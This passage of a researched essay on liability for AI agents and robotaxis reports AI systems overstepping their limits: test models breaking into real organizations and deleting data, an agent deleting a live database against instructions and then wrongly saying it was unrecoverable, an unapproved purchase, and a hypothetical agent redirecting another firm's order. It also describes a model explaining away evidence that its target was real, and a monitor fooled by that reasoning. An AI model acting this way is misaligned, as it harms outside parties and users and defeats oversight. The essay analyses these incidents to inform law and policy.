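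A low average can also hide a specific fault. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety." Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The department said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it stopped freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. The ban will last until Waymo fixes the problems (KQED, 2026, *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

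CalMatters found that many people charged with killing someone on California's roads have kept their licenses. Waymo, by contrast, lost access to every freeway in the state before it had hurt anyone in these incidents. Some of this difference is justified because one person driving into a construction zone by mistake is little evidence of how others drive. All of Waymo's cars run similar software, so the next one may make the same mistake. One correction can also fix the whole fleet, so a ban gives the company a strong reason to find it quickly.

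### Could heavy liability delay safer cars?

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, anything that slows their spread, including large jury awards, could lead to more deaths. Suppose they did a tenth of all American driving and halved the number of deaths on those miles. At the 2025 death toll, they would save about 1,800 lives a year (36,640 × 0.1 × 0.5), so a lawsuit that delayed them by a year would lead to about 1,800 more deaths. Those deaths would be less visible than the harm to the victim in court, because nobody would attribute them to the verdict.

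Human drivers mostly don't pay for the harm they cause. This weakens the usual reply that liability favors safer technology because companies whose cars cause less harm pay less and can undercut their competitors. If human drivers cause 100 injuries like the woman's shattered hip, each with a loss of $200,000, and their insurers pay the common minimum of $25,000 each time, the insurers pay $2.5 million in total. A robotaxi company whose cars cause only 18 such injuries over the same distance, and which pays for them in full, owes more, at $3.6 million.

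The concern about delay is reasonable, but it does not by itself justify having robotaxi companies pay less. Legislators could remove the distortion by requiring human drivers to carry enough insurance to cover serious injuries, which would also help the people they hit. Punitive damages are harder to defend on these grounds because they can far exceed the harm and are difficult to predict. But careful companies have much less to fear if courts reserve punitive damages for companies that knowingly ignored a danger.

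The argument also depends on the product. Waymo has evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. That evidence does not help Tesla defend a 2019 system that relied on the driver to watch the road, and Uber's test car was not yet saving lives. Keeping a second employee in the car would have cost Uber some money and slowed its testing a little. Herzberg's death slowed it much more, because Uber then shut down its Arizona program. The crash also forced other companies to slow their plans for driverless taxis.

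## Harm done by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In the best-known incidents of 2026, AI companies were testing a product when it harmed outsiders, as Uber was in Tempe. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their AI models had entered other companies' computer systems during security tests. Agents in ordinary use have also deleted customers' data and spent their money, and customers bear most of these losses under the contracts they accept.

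### The intrusions

AI developers test how well their models can hack to decide what safeguards to add before release. In Anthropic's tests, models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, the models could reach the internet, and they attacked real organizations.

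Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company conducted after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three intrusions. It found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers all four.

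| Claude model | What it did | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unnamed third parties |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The company and its users |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen credentials to enter a database | Owners of the 15 systems that ran the package, including a security company |
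| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it recognized that the target was real | One company |

Someone hit by a car usually knows it at once. Someone harmed by an AI agent may not, and a victim who does not know about an injury can't sue or make an insurance claim. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January. The victims learned what had happened only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look.

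*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the test. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing.

### From "operational failure" to "recklessness"

Anthropic changed its description of the incidents twice in about six weeks. In July it called them closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behavior and its developers' intentions. It wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably," that these were simulated. It also said that Mythos 5 fell "short of ideal behavior" in how far it went to publish its package.

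In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. By September the company had decided that its July account relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now found "recklessness" and also "biased reasoning," in which the models explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

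The September report was also less reassuring than the July one. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data, but did not mention that the model had deleted records. It also said that its newest model stopped once it recognized that a target was real. In September, it reported that this may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most reruns.

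Anthropic was investigating its own accident, and its first account was flattering compared with its second. But the company did publish the harsher account, release the Mythos 5 transcript and agree to give METR access to its records and staff, while the car industry did nothing comparable with its accident statistics in 1924.

In law, reckless people know about a serious risk and take it anyway, so Anthropic's use of the word "recklessness" needs some care. Anthropic applied it to its models, not to anyone who had left the tests connected to the internet. No person intervened during the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so there was no equivalent of Uber's safety driver to blame. The model could become the moral crumple zone instead, which would be convenient because nobody can sue it or send it to prison. Anthropic did not use the model that way. It wrote in July that it was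 approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, and in September that its testing before release had given it no warning.

News organizations mostly used blunter words than Anthropic. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) that the models had "hacked into" three organizations, while Fox Business wrote in *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) that they had "accessed systems." TechSpot called Anthropic's August wording "corpo-speak." The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) added that the models had done it "on their own." A headline about a model acting on its own, like a crash report that names the car but not the driver, leaves out the people who connected the model to the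 internet and told it to attack something.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Anthropic now requires its prompts to specify what models may not touch, instead of only stating that the models have no internet access. Outside testers had to accept similar rules before resuming.

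These changes address the cause directly, because the four intrusions would not have happened if someone had checked the connection. The models' behavior has improved less. In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behavior on real systems. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

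### Who has paid

Anthropic wrote in July that it had reached two organizations and was working with them to "remediate" the damage. Neither that report nor the August one mentions compensation. The company may have paid for repairs or settled privately, and the victims may have lost little, so it is unclear whether any victim received less than it lost.

OpenAI faces at least two lawsuits over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, neither brought by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued on September 29 under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking anyone again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without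 merit."

LASST relies on a law that covers anyone who "knowingly" enters a computer system without permission or causes it to be entered. A new California statute prevents OpenAI from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST may still have to show what the company knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If that is true, its case is much stronger than it would be if everyone had thought the test was sealed.

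The state of California filed its own suit in November. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Three other companies had indeed acknowledged similar intrusions. OpenAI's models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI's case is more alarming as evidence of what models can do, though ordinary carelessness may be easier to prove in Anthropic's.

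The official actions reported by early December 2026 were all civil or regulatory. Prosecutors would struggle to bring a criminal case, because hacking crimes generally require intent, and a company that believed its test was sealed did not intend to break into anything. Prosecutors had an easier case against Uber's safety driver because negligent homicide requires only a grave failure of care. Most countries have no crime of negligent hacking.

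### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and acknowledged it on September 30. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies have also received such demands, but the FTC has not named them.

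Anthropic warned investors that the FTC's investigation could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models. It also said it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The choice of target may be partly political, since the Trump administration has been in open conflict with the company, but the FTC's interest in the incidents is legitimate.

The FTC's powers are not well suited to the intrusions. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but the organizations that Claude attacked in these tests were not Anthropic's customers. The FTC may find it easier to show that a company misled its own customers about safety, which is presumably why it asked for marketing materials. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order that the company must follow, and can seek penalties if the company breaks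 it.

### Is testing exempt in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce those models' risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their yearly sales. A company with sales of $10 billion could owe up to $300 million, but none of it would go to the organizations whose systems its models had entered.

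OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission, but its AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

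The companies' best legal argument may be that the act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the act is product legislation. It mostly regulates what companies sell or put into service, and a model still in a laboratory has not been sold or put into service. The exemption also has a good policy reason. Developers need to find out what a model can do before they release it, and heavy liability for testing could lead them to test less.

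The Commission responds that developers must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, starting with its first large training run. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the intrusions could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission's position some support. But the act defines this as testing done to gather data outside a laboratory, and Anthropic did not intend its tests to leave the laboratory. Read literally, the act places more duties on a developer that deliberately tests a model on the open internet than on one that does so by mistake.

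I think the Commission's argument is stronger on policy. The exemption makes sense because laboratory tests do not normally affect anyone outside the laboratory, but these tests did. It is uncertain whether a court would read the text that way, and Soares found no consensus among experts.

Even if the act applies, its strongest remedies may not help much. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, but that doesn't help if the model hasn't been released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can also say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. California could stop Waymo's cars from using freeways because Waymo needed permission to drive there, but nobody needs similar permission to test an AI model's hacking skills.

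### A dozen eggs and a deleted database

Ordinary losses from agents attract less attention. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and tip, without asking him first. OpenAI acknowledged that a safeguard requiring the user's approval had failed.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him wrongly that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and said the company would separate customers'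 live databases from the ones its agent works on.

Both companies responded well by the standards of car accidents, but both men had large audiences. A less prominent customer might have to rely on the contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If an agent destroyed records that cost $200,000 to replace, a customer who had paid $20 a month for the past year could claim at most $240 under those terms, or 0.12% of the loss. The common minimum car insurance policy would pay about a hundred times as much.

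Software companies have used such limits for decades, and the case for them is reasonable. A company that charges $20 a month can't insure every customer's business, and the customer knows better what the records are worth and whether they are backed up. The case is weaker for an agent than for a word processor, because the agent itself decides what to delete. Courts may refuse to enforce a limit when the company was grossly negligent or when consumer law forbids it. Large business customers can negotiate better terms.

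The limits do not bind people who never agreed to them. The hundred people in the invoice example could sue the small firm that used the agent, or the deployer, or the developer. But OpenAI's terms also required business users to cover OpenAI's costs when outsiders sued over their use of the service, so the firm could end up paying both its own costs and OpenAI's. Car makers never had contracts requiring drivers to reimburse them when a pedestrian sued.

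A deployer has less protection from claims by its own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

### The misuse defense

Companies can also argue that the user misused the product, as Tesla did when it blamed George McGee for the Key Largo crash. In November 2025, OpenAI argued that misuse had contributed to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Responding to a lawsuit by his parents, the company cited terms that required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him how to get around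 those safeguards.

Under California law, misuse is a complete defense to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI seems unlikely to meet that test, because teenagers commonly use chatbots and some of them are in distress. Lesser misuse can still reduce what the company owes, as the California Supreme Court established in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a case about a man who died when his car's door came open in a crash. The *Benavides* jury divided the blame in a similar way.

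Early rulings give little indication of how courts will treat the misuse defense in chatbot cases. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed a mother to proceed with most of her claims against the chatbot maker Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, which makes the law on foreseeable misuse relevant. But she did not decide whether the boy had misused it, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

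The misuse defense could matter more for agents. A company can write terms that prohibit almost every harmful use. If breaking those terms automatically counted as misuse, the company would seldom be liable, even if users were likely to break them. The Los Angeles jaywalking ordinance had a similar effect on injured pedestrians.

### The five signs so far

The table scores the incidents on the signs of normalization. "Present" means that the sign of tolerance is there.

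| Sign | Anthropic's intrusions | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Operator's eggs | Replit's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral language | Present in July, mostly gone by September | Mixed | Absent | Absent |
| Blame on the victim or user | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Absent |
| Weak criminal sanction | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Payment well below the loss | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear | Partly present: a refund, but the user restored the data |
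| No change in design | Absent | Unclear | Unclear | Absent |

The table omits the Google and Meta intrusions because the public accounts are too brief to score them on most of the signs. It also leans toward incidents that companies disclosed or that happened to people with an audience, which are the ones a company has most reason to apologize for and fix. When an agent deletes the files of a customer without an audience, the only result may be a support ticket. Disclosure is also incomplete. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to send European regulators a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository.

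Few signs of tolerance are clearly present, but Americans in 1920 also readily blamed drivers. The intrusions were new and embarrassing, and the companies could fix their immediate causes cheaply. Tolerance is more likely to appear first for small losses, where the contract already determines who pays and a lawsuit would cost more than the amount lost.

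## The law and insurance that now cover AI agents

A contract can settle what an AI company owes its customers, but people who never signed one must rely on general law. A new European Union law makes it much easier to win a claim over defective software, though only for some kinds of loss. Americans mostly depend on rules that courts developed for people and physical goods. Some insurers have begun excluding AI from ordinary business policies, and others sell separate cover for it.

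### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from December 9. Member states must write the rules into their own law without making them stricter or weaker.

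Liability under the directive is strict. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Products now expressly include software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. Courts judging whether software was defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release.

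For AI in Europe, the directive also settles whether suppliers of parts are liable, which *MacPherson* left open. If a deployer builds a defective model into its product, the victim can claim her whole loss from either the deployer or the developer. The developer is not liable if it can show that the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions.

Suppose an agent that organizes a family's files deletes ten years of photographs. The mother first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, while protecting the developer's trade secrets. If the developer doesn't hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.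 If the developer hands over the logs but the technology is too complex for her to prove her case, she can still win by showing that a defect was likely. National courts will have to decide how likely the defect must be. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Two other provisions apply particularly well to agents. A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a liability cap like the one in OpenAI's terms would not protect it. A company also still owes the full amount when a third party contributed to the harm, such as a criminal who hid instructions in a web page that a defective agent then followed.

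Developers are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense could matter a great deal, because developers often learn about a model's faults only after releasing it. But it is weaker for a model that the developer still controls, for example by continuing to update it, because knowledge that becomes available during that period also counts in deciding whether the defect could have been discovered.

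The directive's main weakness is that it covers few kinds of loss. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. It covers financial losses that follow from one of these kinds of damage, such as wages lost after an injury, but not purely financial losses.

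Few of the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 would qualify. Jason Lemkin's deleted database held business records, and Geoffrey Fowler lost only money on his eggs. The known victims of the intrusions were mostly companies. But parents whose child died after conversations with a chatbot could bring a claim, and so could the family with the photographs.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have filled part of this gap. It would have helped people and companies bring negligence claims over AI for any kind of loss that national law recognized. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and later did so.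 A company that loses money because of someone else's agent therefore depends on national law. French courts generally compensate purely financial losses caused by negligence, but German courts generally don't.

### American courts and AI agents

The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm done by AI agents, so courts apply state tort law. A company that uses an agent may be negligent if, for example, it lets the agent spend money without limit. But courts generally do not let a stranger who has lost only money sue for negligence, although they make exceptions for some relationships.

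The usual reason is that financial losses can spread much further than physical ones. A driver who blocks a bridge may cost thousands of businesses a day's trade. In a 1931 case about accountants, Judge Cardozo, who wrote the *MacPherson* ruling, warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." The concern is reasonable, but the rule especially favors AI agents because so much of their work involves orders, payments and records.

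Product liability has a similar limit, since it covers only injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product, although Judge Conway treated Character Technologies' chatbot app as one.

Under agency law, an employer has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule doesn't cover AI agents, because the law requires an agent to be a person or an organization. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A company can therefore escape liability for something its AI agent did when it would have had to pay for the same act by a human employee.

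A company that supplies software can be a legal agent of the businesses that use it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that they could pursue claims against Workday as an agent of the employers that had handed their screening over to it. Her ruling concerned discrimination law and may not extend to ordinary tort claims.

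Users are much more likely to be bound by what their software does under contract law than under tort law. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. A supplier can therefore usually enforce an order that a customer's agent placed, even though a stranger harmed by the same agent may have no claim.

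### California's AB 316

In California, companies can no longer defend against a stranger's claim by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars this defense for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Some developers had tried to use the defense, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reports that the state's labor federation supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

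AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that someone else was at fault. A company could therefore tell a jury that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, which is close to the argument the law forbids. But the victim can answer this argument with evidence, unlike the forbidden one. Since the intrusions of 2026, a developer would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into outside systems. AB 316 is useful, but it doesn't remove the obstacle facing victims who have lost only money.

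### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table covers proposals, none of which has become law, that would change who can sue over AI or limit what states can do about it.

| Proposal | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley) | Treats AI systems as products and lets victims sue developers under federal law | Introduced in September 2025 |
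| RISE Act (Senator Lummis) | Shields developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they publish technical details | Introduced in June 2025 |
| House draft (Representatives Obernolte and Trahan) | Bars state laws aimed at AI development for three years | Draft released in June 2026 |
| Bipartisan Senate draft | Creates a duty of care for AI companies and overrides state AI laws | Talks had stalled by late September 2026 |
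| House Democrat's draft | Makes it easier to sue AI developers | Draft released |

The House draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

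The draft's ban covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models." Ordinary negligence law does not target AI, so it should survive the ban. But a developer could argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a jury verdict against how it trained a model amounts to a state rule about training. Congress could add a clause protecting lawsuits, as it did in the 1966 car safety act, though *Geier* showed that such a clause may not protect all of them.

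The Senate negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The duty of care they proposed would help victims most if it came with a right to sue. If only the government could enforce it, a company might pay a fine but owe nothing to the people it had harmed. By September 29 it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers the proposal to make it easier to sue developers.

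Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' midterm victories could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance covered AI losses by default because the policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI," and it worries them because they collected no premium for the risk. They had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago and responded by excluding it from ordinary policies and selling cyber insurance separately (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026).

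In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, gave insurers optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies pay when, for example, a customer slips in a shop or a company's product injures someone. The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. ISO's definition of generative AI includes models that produce text or code, so most AI agents would probably count. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes two narrower versions, one for advertising injury alone and the other for injuries and damage under a separate form for products and completed work.

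Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (Clarke, 2025) reported that by November 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission to restrict claims involving AI agents and chatbots. Berkley also wrote what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans.

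An insurer permitted to use an exclusion may not have added it to its policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO versions, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back for fear of losing customers. For a customer that uses AI in every department, a policy that excludes AI covers much less than before.

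Cyber insurers have been more cautious about excluding AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. QBE says it will keep paying when AI leads to an ordinary cyber incident. But PYMNTS cites a Financial Times report that insurers are moving to cap what cyber policies pay for AI losses.

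Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can do expensive damage without one, for example by deleting records through access its owner gave it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted live databases at PocketOS Software, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026). Claims Journal reports that some insurers may also treat an agent's costly decision as a "non-cyber" event if the agent was working as designed.

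### Why the losses are hard to price

Car insurers can set a price because they have records of millions of crashes, most of them unrelated. Insurers of AI agents have few past claims to study, and one fault can affect many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 because of an agent. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, which cost $10 million on average, or $1,000 per company. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have more than 130 claims in a year, so $13 million is nearly always enough to pay them.

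Now suppose that all the companies use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs every one of them $100,000. The insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It would have to keep far more money in reserve and charge for doing so. It would also struggle to learn the right price from experience, because the chance of no claims in the first five years would be 95% if the annual risk were 1% (0.99⁵) and still 77% if it were 5%.

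Real agents fall between these extremes because companies give them different tasks and safeguards. But so many agents share the same few models that the second case is a serious possibility. Jenny Soubra of Verisk, which owns ISO, told Claims Journal that the industry is discussing exclusions for events of this kind, among other areas.

Individual claims are also hard to assess. In the article *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li observes that agents leave thin records of what they did and may respond differently to the same instruction. Past lawsuits are little help in estimating how often an agent will place a ruinous order. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that AI-related suits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, but most AI litigation has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

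### Policies written for AI

Munich Re and the startups Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker nevertheless offer separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS. Annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Some AI policies cover narrower problems, such as a model that performs worse than promised or produces false information.

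Cowbell, a cyber insurer, includes AI incidents in a policy with limits of up to $10 million. In November 2026, it also launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that specifically covers liability for AI agents, aimed at losses outside ordinary cyber and general liability insurance (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

Neither the EU directive nor AB 316 requires anyone to buy insurance for AI agents. A small company without it may be unable to pay a court judgment, like an uninsured driver.

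### A purchasing agent and a $2 million loss

A pump maker tells its AI purchasing agent to obtain scarce motors within a week. A supplier has given the agent a login to its ordering system. The agent finds that it can also change other customers' orders, and it redirects a shipment meant for a boiler maker. The boiler maker's factory stands idle, and the company loses $2 million in profit. The pump maker is the user, the software company that sold it the agent is the deployer, and a third company is the model's developer.

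The boiler maker could sue the pump maker for negligence, but would have to prove that the pump maker was careless, perhaps because no employee reviewed the agent's changes, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. In California, the pump maker could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense. But the boiler maker has lost only money, so an American court would probably reject the claim unless an exception applied.

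If a human buyer at the pump maker had knowingly taken the motors, the boiler maker could have sued for deliberate interference with its contract, and the pump maker would probably have had to pay for what its employee did. That claim requires intent, and no person at the pump maker intended to interfere. Chubb warns that businesses may be held responsible for an AI system they authorized and relied on, much as they are for an employee, even if the system's vendor contributed to the failure. Chubb is right to warn them, but courts have not generally accepted that reasoning for a loss like this one.

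Claims against the deployer and the developer face the same obstacle, since product liability does not cover a stranger's lost profits. The new EU directive would not cover the loss either, because the victim is a company and the loss is purely financial.

The boiler maker's best chance may be to sue the supplier for failing to deliver the motors, if their contract allows claims for lost profits. The supplier could then sue the pump maker for breaking the rules of the ordering system. The pump maker could seek compensation from the deployer, but their contract might limit the deployer's liability to a year's fees. If those fees were $60,000, the pump maker would recover 3% of the $2 million.

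The legal position changes if the loss is physical. Suppose the agent instead buys cheap, uncertified batteries, which catch fire in the pump maker's warehouse and destroy $2 million of a neighboring company's stock. The neighbor can sue the pump maker for negligence without overcoming the rule on financial losses, and the battery manufacturer over a defective product. A claim against the deployer or developer would be harder, because the neighbor would have to show that a fault in the software led to the purchase and that a fire was a foreseeable result.

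| Policy | Idle factory | Warehouse fire |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker's general liability policy | No, because nobody was hurt and nothing physical was damaged | Yes, unless it has an AI exclusion that applies |
| Pump maker's cyber policy | Doubtful, because the agent had a valid login | Probably not, because there was no security event |
| Pump maker's AI agent policy, if it has one | Possibly, if it covers other companies' financial losses | Possibly, if it covers property damage |
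| Deployer's policy for technology errors | Possibly, if the deployer is liable | Usually not, because such policies tend to exclude property damage |

The general liability policy would not have paid for the idle factory even without the new exclusions. The exclusions matter much more for the fire. The insurer would argue that the damage arose out of generative AI because an AI agent chose the batteries. The pump maker would reply that it arose out of a bad battery, which would have caught fire no matter who ordered it. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly the exclusions apply, and as of July no leading case had settled this.

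If the pump maker won that argument, its insurer would pay up to the policy limit, which for a small business is often $1 million per incident. If the pump maker lost and had no AI policy, the neighbor could collect only what the pump maker owned. With $500,000 in assets, it could cover at most a quarter of the loss.

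## Whether AI harm is likely to be tolerated as car deaths were

Victims of AI agents may recover as little of their losses as victims of uninsured drivers did around 1930. People can get angry about poor compensation or come to expect it, depending on who gets hurt, whom they blame and how much they want the product.

### Comparing the causes

Several conditions helped Americans get used to car deaths. Some of them also hold for AI agents.

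| What helped Americans tolerate car deaths | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Many people wanted to drive | Partly: many people use AI, but fewer rely on agents |
| Deaths came one at a time, in different places | Yes for lost files and wrong orders, but one fault can also reach many users at once |
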